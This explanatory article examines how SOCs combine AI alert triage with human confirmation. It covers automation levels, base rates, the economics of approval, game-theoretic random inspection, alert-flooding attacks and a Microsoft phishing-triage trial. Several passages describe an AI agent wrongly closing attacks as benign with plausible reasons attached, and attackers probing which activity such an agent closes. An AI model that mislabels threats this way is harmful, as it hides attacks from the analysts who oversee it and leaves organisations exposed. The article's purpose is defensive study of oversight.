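# Human confirmation of AI-triaged security alerts, and what happens to alerts no analyst examines

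## How a security alert is handled, and where a person can intervene

Alert triage is the work of deciding which warnings from an organisation's security software indicate a real attack. The people who do it work in a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to intrusions. Detection tools raise an alert when recorded activity matches a rule or a model of suspicious behaviour. Legitimate work often matches too, so nearly all alerts are harmless, and there are usually more than the team can read. Organisations first used filters and scripts to manage the volume. Many now use AI systems that investigate alerts, close them and sometimes take action on the organisation's computers.

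Anyone who runs an AI triage system must decide how much human review its judgements need before software acts on them, and what to do about alerts that no person opens. Much of the published evidence on both questions comes from companies that sell triage products.

### From a command on a laptop to a decision

Suppose that at 10:05 a laptop in an accounts department runs a PowerShell command encoded in Base64. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows, and Base64 turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Attackers encode commands to get them past simple filters, but administrators also do it, mostly to keep quotation marks and line breaks intact. A logging tool on the laptop records the time, the user, the full command and the program that started PowerShell (its parent process). It sends the record to the security information and event management system (SIEM),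 a central store of logs that analysts can search.

A detection rule is often just a saved search over that store. Splunk, a large SIEM vendor, provides a rule for this behaviour called *Malicious PowerShell Process*, which is off by default. Once a customer enables it, the default schedule runs the search at the start of every hour. The 10:05 command therefore produces an alert at about 11:00, which gives an attacker who typed it most of an hour to act before the alert.

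A tier-1 analyst, who does the first sorting, now opens the alert and decodes the string. CyberDefenders' training guide *Encoded PowerShell Detection* advises analysts to check the decoded text for further layers of encoding, and also to examine the parent process (the program that started PowerShell) and the network traffic, which are often more conclusive than the text. If a Word document started PowerShell and PowerShell then contacted an unfamiliar server, this is probably an intrusion. If the company's software-deployment tool started it, and four hundred other laptops ran the same command that morning, it is probably an update. Palo Alto Networks' *PowerShell runs suspicious base64-encoded commands*, which documents a rival product's alert, lists only two checks: whether the parent process is malicious, and what else that PowerShell session did. Elastic's *Suspicious Windows Powershell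 Arguments* includes a longer investigation guide. Elastic drafted the guide with generative AI and then reviewed it, and recommends that customers validate it for their own environment.

The update is what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls a benign trigger. The rule matched correctly, but the activity is legitimate in that environment, which an analyst can only find out by checking local context. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. Closing an alert about a real attack by mistake can therefore let the attack continue.

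An escalated alert goes to tier 2, where an analyst checks whether the account has logged in elsewhere and whether other machines have contacted the same server. The analyst then decides whether to stop the process, quarantine a file, disable the account, or disconnect the laptop from the network. Tier-3 analysts search for attacks that raised no alert and examine compromised machines in detail. Some schemes add a fourth tier for policy and risk.

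*SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, describes a SOC that receives thousands of raw alerts a day, hundreds of which still need a person after filtering and the removal of duplicates. In its user study, analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, slightly more than the combined eight-hour shifts of nine analysts. Even a few rules can fill a queue. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week on a company network from six rules of a single tool.

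### Playbooks, classifiers and agents

Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of if-then steps. A playbook for the laptop might close the alert if the deployment tool is the parent process, isolate the laptop if the decoded command contacts an address on a blocklist, and otherwise pass the alert to tier 1. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) notes that such rigid rules often fail to adapt to new attack patterns.

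A trained classifier replaces the hand-written conditions with a statistical model, typically one fitted to alerts that analysts have already judged. It scores each alert using features such as its type, the time of day, how often the same alert has fired and how much the machine matters to the business. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, defines a filter's aim as minimising P(suppress | malicious), the probability that the filter discards an alert given that it comes from an attack, while discarding at least a target share of all alerts. The survey gives under 2% as a typical limit for that probability in production systems. An attack that an analyst mistakenly closed as harmless enters the training data as an example of a harmless alert.

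An agent built on a large language model chooses what evidence to gather as it investigates. It reads the alert, searches the SIEM and uses the results to choose the next search. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier systems on this basis, since earlier systems may use plenty of context but do not decide what else to look up when the evidence falls short. An agent working on the laptop alert could decode the command, look up the parent process and then check whether other machines ran the same thing, much as the analyst did. It can also write out its reasons, which a person can inspect and overrule, but it decides for itself when to stop searching.

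### The verdict and the action

A verdict is the judgement that an alert is malicious or benign. An organisation can automate the verdict without automating the action that follows, such as isolating a laptop, or automate the action without the verdict. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extends this separation to automation in general. It distinguishes acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and allows each its own level of automation.

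Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, part of the documentation for its Defender security software, describes automated investigations that give each piece of evidence one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious or no threats found. A separate setting determines what happens next. Under full automation, the software quarantines a malicious file without asking for approval. Under the strictest semi-automatic setting, the same verdict only produces a request for approval. An intermediate setting requires approval for files in core folders, such as the Windows directory, but lets the software remove files elsewhere without it.

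Mohsin and colleagues reduce all this to one scale. They define autonomy A as a number between 0 and 1 that rises with trust and falls with the task's complexity and risk, and they set human involvement at H = 1 − A. The scale works for a single task, but one value cannot describe a whole SOC in which an agent closes benign alerts on its own and must ask before it isolates a laptop. This common arrangement can be called a resolve-benign protocol, in which people review only the alerts that the AI judges malicious. Closing an alert is also an action, although it changes nothing on the laptop, and a SOC that requires approval for every remedy may not require it for closures.

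### Four degrees of human involvement

The most important feature of a human check is its timing. With prior approval, the software proposes isolating a laptop and waits for an analyst to approve. With a veto window, it notifies analysts and isolates the laptop after, say, ten minutes unless one of them objects. With later review, it isolates the laptop immediately, and an analyst then confirms or reverses the step. Otherwise, nobody checks unless a user complains or an attack is discovered some other way.

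Trade literature describes humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but writers use these terms loosely. Mohsin and colleagues title the fourth of their five levels "Human-in-the-Loop", then describe analysts who supervise and step in only for exceptions, which they call human-on-the-loop in the next lines. It is less confusing to describe when a person can intervene.

If no analyst responds, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system with a veto window acts. In Microsoft's approval system, according to its documentation, pending actions time out after seven days, with the same effect as a rejection. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post by Everywan, reports that this wording was still in place on 31 August 2026. It adds that the strictest approval setting remained the default for customers who joined before 16 August 2020 and never defined device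 groups. Everywan suspects that some of these customers have spent years receiving proposals that nobody answered, but it gives no count. The firm sells managed security services, so it benefits from such worries.

According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), from early September 2026 Defender for Endpoint, the version for individual computers, no longer runs these investigations as a separate step. Detection and response happen inside the antivirus software instead. The investigations will no longer appear as a distinct type, so customers can't count them separately, and Microsoft warns that this may affect monitoring and reporting.

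Reviewing an action afterwards protects an organisation only to the extent that the action can be reversed. If a laptop in the accounts department is wrongly isolated, an analyst can reconnect it, and the department loses a morning's work. Reopening a wrongly closed alert does not undo what the attacker did in the days it was closed.

### What becomes of an alert that no analyst examines

Such an alert can end in one of five ways. The earliest is suppression, where a change to a rule or filter keeps certain activity from raising an alert. Splunk's rule comes with an empty filter for this purpose, which customers can fill in without changing the search. If the SOC enters the name of its deployment tool, the morning's update raises no alerts, but neither does an attacker who has taken over the tool. The activity is still logged, but counts of alerts don't include it.

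Software can also merge one alert into another. Palo Alto Networks sets a deduplication period of one day for its encoded-command alert, so analysts don't have to handle each repeat separately. An analyst who closes the first alert also closes its repeats, including any that differed in a way that mattered. DeepCASE, a research system that Ndichu and colleagues describe, goes further and groups similar sequences of events, then has analysts label whole groups. Its developers reported that it cut workload by just over 90%. However, an analyst who looks at a few alerts in a group has "seen" the rest only in a loose sense.

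A fixed rule may close the alert, as the playbook did when it recognised the deployment tool. An AI may instead investigate the alert and close it, which makes it a machine-closed alert.

Finally, the alert may wait until it expires. Uetz and colleagues model a SOC whose analysts work through alerts from highest to lowest risk score until they run out of time, and never read the rest. Palo Alto Networks rates its encoded-command alert as low severity, so in a queue sorted by severity the accounts laptop's alert would be near the bottom even if an attacker were using the laptop. Uetz and colleagues tested ways of ordering alerts on eight sets of alerts, most from test networks, using a measure where 0.5 means a random order and 1 means every attack alert ranks above every false one. Sorting by severity scored 0.72 on average. A combination of five simple signals, including how rare an alert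 is and how many different rules fired on the same machine, scored 0.92.

An alert is uninvestigated if neither a person nor a machine gathered evidence about it before it closed or expired. This includes expired alerts and most alerts that a fixed rule closes, because matching a field in the alert gathers no new evidence. A machine-closed alert counts as investigated, even though no person has seen it. An AI can therefore reduce the number of uninvestigated alerts while the number that no person sees grows.

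### What the uninvestigated rate counts

Ndichu and colleagues formally define each alert as having a true label, malicious or benign, and a label from the analyst, which may be missing.

- The uninvestigated rate is the number of alerts with no decision, divided by all alerts.
- The false-positive rate is the number of benign alerts that the analyst labels malicious, divided by all benign alerts.
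- The decline in decision quality is ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours of a shift. If accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, the decline is 7 percentage points.

They then define alert fatigue as a state in which at least one of these exceeds a limit the site sets for itself. Uetz and colleagues use the term in its more familiar sense, for analysts who face so many false alerts that they tend to miss real attacks. The formal definition makes fatigue easier to measure but harder to compare between SOCs, since one can count as fatigued while another with identical figures does not. The survey bases the decline over a shift on analysts' impressions and practitioners' accounts, which are weaker support than the formula suggests.

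A benign alert that nobody opens still counts in the denominator of the false-positive rate, so a team can lower that rate by opening fewer alerts. Practitioners often use the same name for a different quantity, the share of raised alerts that prove false. The fall from 78% to 48% that Uetz and colleagues quote from one deployment is almost certainly in that share. The uninvestigated rate counts alerts without a decision, whether or not anyone gathered evidence on them. Its formula refers to the analyst's label, so it is unclear whether an AI's verdict counts as a decision.

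In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 200 alerts in a day, including one from each of four separate attacks, and its analysts have time to examine 60. In the first arrangement, they work down a ranked list and leave the rest unexamined. In the second, they do the same, but someone marks the rest benign in bulk at the end of the day. In the third, an AI agent investigates all 200, closes 170 and escalates 30, which the analysts examine. The analysts recognise every attack they look at. Two of the four attacks are among the 60 alerts they examine in the first two arrangements, and in the third the agent escalates two attacks and wrongly closes the other two.

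| | Ranked list | Ranked list, leftovers closed in bulk | AI agent investigates all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts without a decision | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninvestigated rate by the formula | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts on which nobody and nothing gathered evidence | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Alerts that no person examined | 140 | 140 | 170 |
| Attacks missed | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rate in the last column is zero only if the agent's verdict counts as a decision. If only analysts' labels count, it is 85%, which is worse than before the SOC bought the agent. Accuracy is also misleading, because an analyst who closed all 200 alerts without reading them would be right 98% of the time but miss every attack.

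In this example, the agent halved the number of alerts the analysts had to examine. But the two attacks it missed are now labeled benign, with reasons attached, whereas under the ranked list they sat in a backlog that everyone knew was unread. The uninvestigated rate would still have been zero if the agent had escalated all four attacks or closed all four. To tell these cases apart, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the closed alerts (an audit sample) and count the attacks in it.

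## Theory: rare attacks, limited attention and the cost of a wrong action

In practice, attacks are much rarer than the four in 200 alerts in that example. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, came from real attacks. At that rate, 99% of the alerts a triage system flags can be false alarms even if it classifies 99% of all alerts correctly.

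### Why most flagged alerts are harmless

Take a million alerts, 100 of them from attacks, and an AI that flags 97% of the attacks as malicious along with 1% of the harmless alerts. It flags 97 attacks and 9,999 harmless alerts, so about one flagged alert in a hundred is real. Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of a flag given an attack into the chance of an attack given a flag, gives the same result:

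P(attack | flag) = (0.0001 × 0.97) / (0.0001 × 0.97 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0096

A higher detection rate would hardly help, since an AI that flagged all 100 attacks would still flag 9,999 harmless alerts. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For nine in ten flagged alerts to be attacks, the AI could wrongly flag only about 11 of the million alerts, or roughly 1 in 100,000.

People often judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2%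 of alarms would be real, and the site's security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson thought the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

He conceded that his probabilities were subjective. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he added that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security operator will tolerate. He relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

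A second check greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose analysts examine the 10,096 flagged alerts and are exactly as accurate as the AI, with errors unrelated to its errors. They would confirm 94 attacks and mistake 100 harmless alerts for attacks, so about half of the alerts they confirm would be real, compared with one in a hundred of those the AI flagged. They would also miss three attacks that the AI had caught. However, an analyst who mainly reads the AI's summary of the logs will tend to repeat its mistakes, which reduces the benefit of the second check.

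The same arithmetic makes closed alerts look safe. In the example, the AI closes 989,904 alerts, of which three, or one in 330,000, come from attacks. Closing every alert unread would also be right 99.99% of the time. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When attacks are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. A vendor's closure accuracy figure is therefore almost useless for judging how many attacks the product misses.

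### When confirmation is worth the delay

A flagged alert with a 1% chance of being a real attack may still deserve an analyst's time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a standard rule from decision theory, which is to escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The paper sets the cost of a miss at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. That threshold would close every alert the AI flagged in the example above. To justify escalation at a 1% chance, a miss must cost about 100 times as much as a false alarm, which is plausible for a serious intrusion.

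Chowdhury and Tanvir report that their method cut losses by orders of magnitude on a public network traffic dataset. No analysts took part, so they simulated an over-trusting analyst with a fixed rule of escalating at a score of 0.7 or more. They also judged the results by the same kind of cost weighting they had used to derive their own threshold. Their threshold rule is sound, but the simulation is weak evidence about human analysts.

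Escalating a harmless alert wastes time, whereas an automated remedy can also stop a business from working. Whether a person should approve the remedy first depends on these quantities:

- p is the probability that the alert comes from an attack.
- B is the benefit of acting at once on a real attack, compared with doing nothing.
- D is the damage from acting on a harmless alert.
- d is the part of B that is lost while the action waits for approval.
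- h is the cost of the reviewer's time.
- s and f are the chances that the reviewer approves a right action and a wrong one.

Acting at once is worth pB − (1−p)D on average. Confirming first is worth ps(B−d) − (1−p)fD − h. Subtracting one from the other shows that confirmation is better when

(1−p)(1−f)D > p[B − s(B−d)] + h

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents. The right side is the harm and expense the reviewer adds by rejecting some correct actions, delaying the others and taking up paid time.

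Let p = 0.9, B = 100, s = 0.9, f = 0.5, d = 10 and h = 0.5. The right side is 0.9 × (100 − 81) + 0.5 = 17.6. If the action isolates one laptop and D is 20, the left side is 1, so the software should act at once. If the action shuts down the server that takes the company's orders and D is 2,000, the left side is 100, so confirmation is better.

| Damage of a wrong action (D) | Act at once | Confirm first | Do nothing |
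|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 | 71.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −110 | −27.6 | 0 |

The inequality compares only two options, and at D = 2,000 both are worse than doing nothing. The SOC should then gather more evidence or find a less disruptive remedy, such as disabling one account. With these numbers, confirmation is the best of the three options only when D is between 352 and 1,448. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a different middle course, waiting-time policies, which avoid both the expense of acting on every signal and the futility of ignoring them all.

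As f approaches 1, the left side of the inequality approaches zero and the right side does not. A reviewer who approves everything, so that s and f are both 1, produces the same actions as full automation, only later and at the cost of a salary. In the example this makes the SOC 9.5 units worse off per alert. Confirmation can fail well before that point. It is the best option for some value of D only if

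f < [ps(B−d) − h] / (pB)

which is about 0.80 here. Above that, any action harmful enough to need this reviewer is too harmful to attempt even with the reviewer's approval. Measured rates of reviewer error therefore matter more to the decision than whether an approval button exists.

Proposals that nobody answers also change s and f: a veto window raises both, and prior approval lowers both.

The calculation depends on an accurate p, and an AI trained or tuned on data with many attacks will tend to overstate p where attacks are rare. If the AI reports 0.9 but the true probability is 0.5, confirmation is better than acting at once when D exceeds 40, not the 352 implied by the reported value. The calculation also treats s and f as fixed, but a reviewer who has approved fifty correct proposals in a row may read the next one less carefully.

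The same test applies to closing an alert. Suppose reviewing a closure costs $10, delay costs nothing, and the reviewer accepts every correct closure and catches half of the wrong ones. If one closed alert in 330,000 comes from an attack, reviewing every closure pays only when a missed attack costs more than $6.6 million. If the AI detects only half of attacks, about one closure in 20,000 is wrong and the break-even cost falls to about $400,000, even though more than 99.99% of closures are correct in both cases.

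### Many alerts briefly, or a few in depth

The cost h is larger than a reviewer's pay for the minutes spent, because those minutes could have gone to other alerts. Suppose a team has 1,800 analyst minutes a day and a queue of 900 alerts. It can spend two minutes on each alert, or twenty minutes on each of 90. The share of attacks it finds is

R(n) × q(t)

where R(n) is the share of attacks among the n alerts it reads, and q(t) is the chance that an analyst recognises an attack after t minutes. Reading 90 alerts in depth is better when R(90) is greater than q(2)/q(20).

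If an analyst finds 90% of attacks in twenty minutes per alert, and 90% of those that remain in each further twenty minutes, then q(t) = 1 − 10^(−t/20), and two minutes per alert reveals 21%. Spending twenty minutes on each alert in the top tenth of the queue finds more attacks than spending two minutes on every alert if that tenth contains more than about 23% of the attacks, compared with the 10% it would contain in a random order.

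The table below compares a random order with two rankings from the tests by Uetz and colleagues, one by severity (score 0.72) and one by five combined signals (0.92). For each score, R is calculated as the fraction of the queue that the team reads, raised to a power chosen to match the score. Other curves have the same score, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| How the team spends 1,800 minutes | Random order | Ranking score 0.72 | Ranking score 0.92 |
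|---|---|---|---|
| 900 alerts, 2 minutes each | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 300 alerts, 6 minutes each | 17% | 33% | 45% |
| 90 alerts, 20 minutes each | 9% | 37% | 74% |
| 45 alerts, 40 minutes each | 5% | 31% | 76% |

Without a useful ranking, the team should look briefly at every alert. The better the ranking, the fewer alerts the team should read and the longer it should spend on each. If the same staff must look at more alerts, each one gets less time. If the queue grows to 1,800 and every alert gets one minute, the share of attacks found drops from 21% to 11%.

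These results depend on the first minutes being the most productive. If an analyst needs five minutes to run the first log search, a two-minute look may reveal only 2% of attacks. Spending longer on 90 alerts chosen at random would then catch more attacks (9%) than spending two minutes on each of the 900 (2%). *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security operations, assumes 10 minutes of total effort for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. It allots a fifth of that time to triage and half to analysis, so two minutes would cover the triage of a low-severity alert and none of the analysis. These figures come from operational experience that senior practitioners reviewed, because no standard method exists for measuring effort by task. Published industry figures mostly record elapsed time, which includes waiting. The choice between brief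 looks at every alert and longer looks at some therefore depends on the shape of q(t), which is largely guesswork.

A team that knows each alert's probability p of being an attack finds the most attacks by spending 20 × log10(p/p₀) minutes on each alert, where the cut-off p₀ is set so that the total uses up the team's time budget. Above the cut-off, an alert ten times as likely to be an attack gets 20 more minutes. Alerts below the cut-off get no time on any day, which is efficient only as long as attackers do not know where it is.

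### Queues with no slack

Alerts also arrive unevenly, which a daily budget does not capture. Ankit Shah, Rajesh Ganesan and their collaborators have published a series of models of analyst workload, including two in 2019. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* accounts for timeliness, budget and the mix of junior and expert analysts, since the quality of the analysis depends on that mix. *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Selection of Alerts for Investigation* starts from the gap between the analyst time that alerts need and the time available.

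*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) has the most detailed figures. It tests an earlier scheduling system that the group developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. On average, 1,919 alerts arrive each hour, and the regular staff can inspect 1,920. For random arrivals and a fixed inspection time, queueing theory gives a long-run average backlog of ρ²/(2(1−ρ)), where ρ is arrivals divided by capacity. Here that is about 960 alerts. If the staff could inspect 2,020 an hour, 5% more, the average backlog would be about nine. A SOC that staffs exactly for its average load will therefore always be behind, even on days without an incident.

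The centre in the study wanted the average wait to stay under an hour and treated more than four hours as unacceptable. To absorb surges, it had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections per two weeks, which a learned policy released when the backlog grew. Ten extra analysts could add 2,400 inspections an hour, or one every 15 seconds per analyst. Each inspection is a first look to decide how severe an alert is. The model measures only how long alerts wait for that look, not whether 15 seconds is enough to recognise an attack, so analysts could miss many attacks even when the queue is short.

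### Learning which alerts to hand over

Sending analysts the alerts on which the AI is least confident is a common way to divide the work, but it can waste their time because they may find the same alerts just as hard. Learning to defer trains a model to decide which cases to hand to a person, based partly on how well that person is likely to do. Training penalises errors by whoever makes the decision, the model or the person, and adds a penalty for each handover. The resulting rule is to hand over an alert when the AI's expected loss exceeds the analyst's expected loss plus the handover penalty.

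Suppose the expected loss per alert on administrators' scripts is 10 if the AI decides and 9 if an analyst does. For logins from new countries the losses are 6 and 1, and for documents that start PowerShell they are 3 and 1. A rule that sends analysts the alerts on which the AI does worst starts with the scripts, where an analyst reduces the expected loss by 1. Learning to defer uses the difference between the two losses, so it starts with the logins, where the reduction is 5.

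The basic method treats each alert separately, so on a busy day it could hand over more alerts than analysts can read. With a fixed number of reviews, the model should rank alerts by how much a person would improve the decision and stop when the reviews run out. If reviews differ in length, it should rank alerts by gain per minute. For example, if a login takes ten minutes to check and a document takes two, documents come first, because they save one unit per minute and logins save half a unit. A SOC must also reserve some capacity for alerts that arrive in the afternoon. Analysts who receive more handovers may also make more mistakes, which reduces the benefit of handing alerts over.

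Getting the training data is harder still. Training the model to estimate how often analysts err on each kind of alert requires both their decisions and the truth about the same alerts. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, analysts see very few real attacks in their ordinary work, and closed alerts are rarely checked later. A SOC could plant simulated attacks, if they resemble real ones closely enough. Ndichu and colleagues' core studies include a 2025 preprint on a model of this kind for security alerts, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback. They admitted it under an exception to their usual requirement of peer review or at least ten citations.

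### Attackers who know what analysts skip

So far the attacker has been a probability. A real attacker may learn which alerts analysts ignore and choose methods that raise only those.

In a simple example, a system raises 100 high-priority and 100 low-priority alerts a day. Analysts can examine 100 in total, and they recognise any attack they examine. An attacker who escapes detection gains 10 if the attack triggered a high-priority alert and 4 if it triggered a low-priority one. If the analysts examine only the high-priority alerts, the attacker uses a low-priority attack and gains 4 every time. If they choose 100 alerts at random, the attacker uses a high-priority attack, escapes half the time and gains 5 on average. If they randomly pick about 71 high-priority and 29 low-priority alerts, either kind of attack gains about 2.9 on average, the lowest average gain they can achieve against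 an attacker who knows the odds.

The mixed policy helps because attackers can adapt. Suppose they do not, and nine in ten use the high-priority route out of habit. Reading only high-priority alerts then leads to a loss of 0.4 per attack, while the loss under the mixed policy is still 2.9. Random inspection therefore reduces losses when attackers study their targets, but increases them when attackers are predictable.

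Game-theoretic models extend this to many kinds of alert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017), the defender assigns probabilities to different orderings of alert types, draws one ordering at random, and investigates alerts in that order until the budget runs out. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which ordering the defender will draw. Within each type, analysts take alerts in random order so that an attacker cannot avoid investigation by timing an attack carefully. The paper proves that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. It offers a practical method and applies it to synthetic data and to access logs from a medical centre's electronic records.

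Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017) worked with US Air Force experts on the model in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, which adds analysts who differ in speed and skill. The Air Force's networks produce millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after filtering. In simulations with 20 systems, ten analysts and four types of alert, the defender's average result was −7.52 under the game-theoretic policy, −9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems first, and −9.65 when they chose at random. As in the small example, the calculated mixture did best and pure chance did worst. The 17% improvement over strict priority comes from simulations that drew the stakes at random and assumed an attacker who responds perfectly, not from measurements in a SOC.

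Both models cover a single round. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) model multiple rounds, with an attacker who can see every open alert and every past inspection and a defender who sees only the alerts. To find a policy, they alternately train an attacker against the defender's current policies and a defender against the attacker's. They report better results than the alternatives in intrusion and fraud detection, and in nearly all cases where some of their assumptions were false.

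None of the three models includes an AI that closes alerts, but such an AI gives attackers the same opening. An attacker who buys the same product can test which activity it classifies as benign. If people review a random sample of closed alerts, the attacker cannot be certain that an alert the AI closes will go unread. The sample should favour closures where a mistake would do the most harm, including those the AI made with high confidence.

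### Attacks on attention itself

An attacker can also flood the queue without manipulating the ranking. Shah and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of the backlog and of the defender's remaining reserve, and let it send extra alerts. With a budget equal to the reserve and a daily limit, the attacker never pushed the average wait above two hours in 500 runs. With a budget 10% larger, it pushed the wait past the four-hour limit in 22% of hours. That larger budget comes to about 94 alerts an hour, only 5% above the normal volume.

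A second attack exploited a staffing rule. The centre could call in extra analysts only in blocks of 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, so the attacker sent alerts in groups of 30 to use up more analyst time than the alerts needed. The wait exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. After the researchers retrained the defender's policy on this attack, the wait stayed under two hours in 95% of hours. But retraining cannot make up for a real shortage of analysts, and the researchers prove that an attacker whose budget exceeds the reserve by more than 4,800 alerts can force a backlog close to the four-hour limit against any policy.

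A flood of alerts can distract analysts as well as cause long waits. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, model feints, which are low-effort attacks meant to trigger alerts and draw analysts away from a real attack. In their example, repeated failed logins to a database occupy the operators while the attacker slowly changes the temperature of a reactor. Each new alert can interrupt an inspection before the operator finishes it. Their system therefore makes some categories of alert less noticeable, so that operators complete more of the inspections they begin. In simulation this reduced risk by up to 20%. Their model of the operator combines expertise, stress and efficiency using general findings from psychology, and they did not test it on analysts at work.

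The advice to hide some alerts partly conflicts with the advice to inspect low-priority alerts at random. If analysts never see a category of alerts, an attacker who discovers this can safely use attacks that trigger only those alerts. A SOC can reconcile the two by keeping low-priority alerts out of the live queue and reviewing a random sample later, without interruptions, although the damage may already be done by then.

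Several assumptions in these models are unlikely to hold in a SOC. Laszka and colleagues assume that investigating any alert from an attack reveals the attack, and Tong and colleagues assume that a timely investigation stops it. Schlenker and colleagues allow for differences in skill, but someone must put a number on each analyst's skill with each kind of attack. If analysts recognise only a fifth of attacks in a brief look, random inspection deters attackers much less than the models predict.

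The models also need a list of possible attacks, with the alerts each one raises and the loss it causes. No policy for ordering alerts can catch an attack that raises none. All three models assume that the normal volume of false alarms is known from past logs, but a software update can change it suddenly, and attackers can change it deliberately by flooding the system with alerts. The assumption that attackers know the defender's policy is deliberately pessimistic. Tong and colleagues argue that a less informed attacker can only help the defender. This is true of a fixed policy, but a defender who plans for the worst case still gives up some detection of ordinary attacks.

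Even with most of these failures, there is still a case for inspecting some low-priority alerts at random, because it requires only that attackers sometimes adapt and that analysts sometimes recognise what they see. However, the exact proportions no longer hold. Random inspection also provides an audit sample, provided the SOC records each alert's chance of being chosen and weights the results accordingly.

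## Experiments with analysts who see an AI's verdict

The confirmation inequality depends on how often a reviewer approves correct verdicts and how often they approve wrong ones. Only experiments with people can measure these rates, and the security field has few such experiments. Chowdhury and Tanvir, who used a simulated analyst, call such studies scant and propose a protocol for one. The most informative experiment so far is a randomised trial at Microsoft, because researchers deliberately gave some analysts wrong advice.

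### The Microsoft trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the emails they report are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that judges each reported email malicious or benign and writes a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how the agent affects the analysts who use it. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product.

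The trial used 93 emails, a random selection from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each of 167 analysts from outside the company then worked through a queue of 25 emails and labelled every one malicious or not, with no chance to go back. A folder for each email held screenshots, the text, the links, pictures of the pages they led to and safe copies of any attachments. Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

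- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and the emails it judged malicious came first. These analysts also learned that its malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its benign verdicts about 95%.
- The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and no mention of AI.

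The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would handle them. To simulate a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict to benign and attached an explanation from a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a real one. Each queue held five attacks, one of them falsely marked benign, and 20 harmless emails, one of them falsely marked malicious. This gave the agent 80% precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that are right) and 80% recall (the share of attacks it flags), both close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples.

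Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy together. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort $35.

### Where the gain came from

In the most favourable scenario, the Aware group would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group if it had followed the resolve-benign protocol, as Microsoft's product does. The group actually reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the protocol's results afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93. With 20% malicious and the planted errors included, the factor is 3.1.

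Much of this gain follows arithmetically from removing benign emails from the queue. If 12% of emails are attacks and a perfect agent removes all the others, an analyst sees an attack about eight times as often. Bono estimates that 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent judged benign and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. He separated the two effects by applying the same calculation to the Blind group, which had the sorted queue without the verdicts or explanations.

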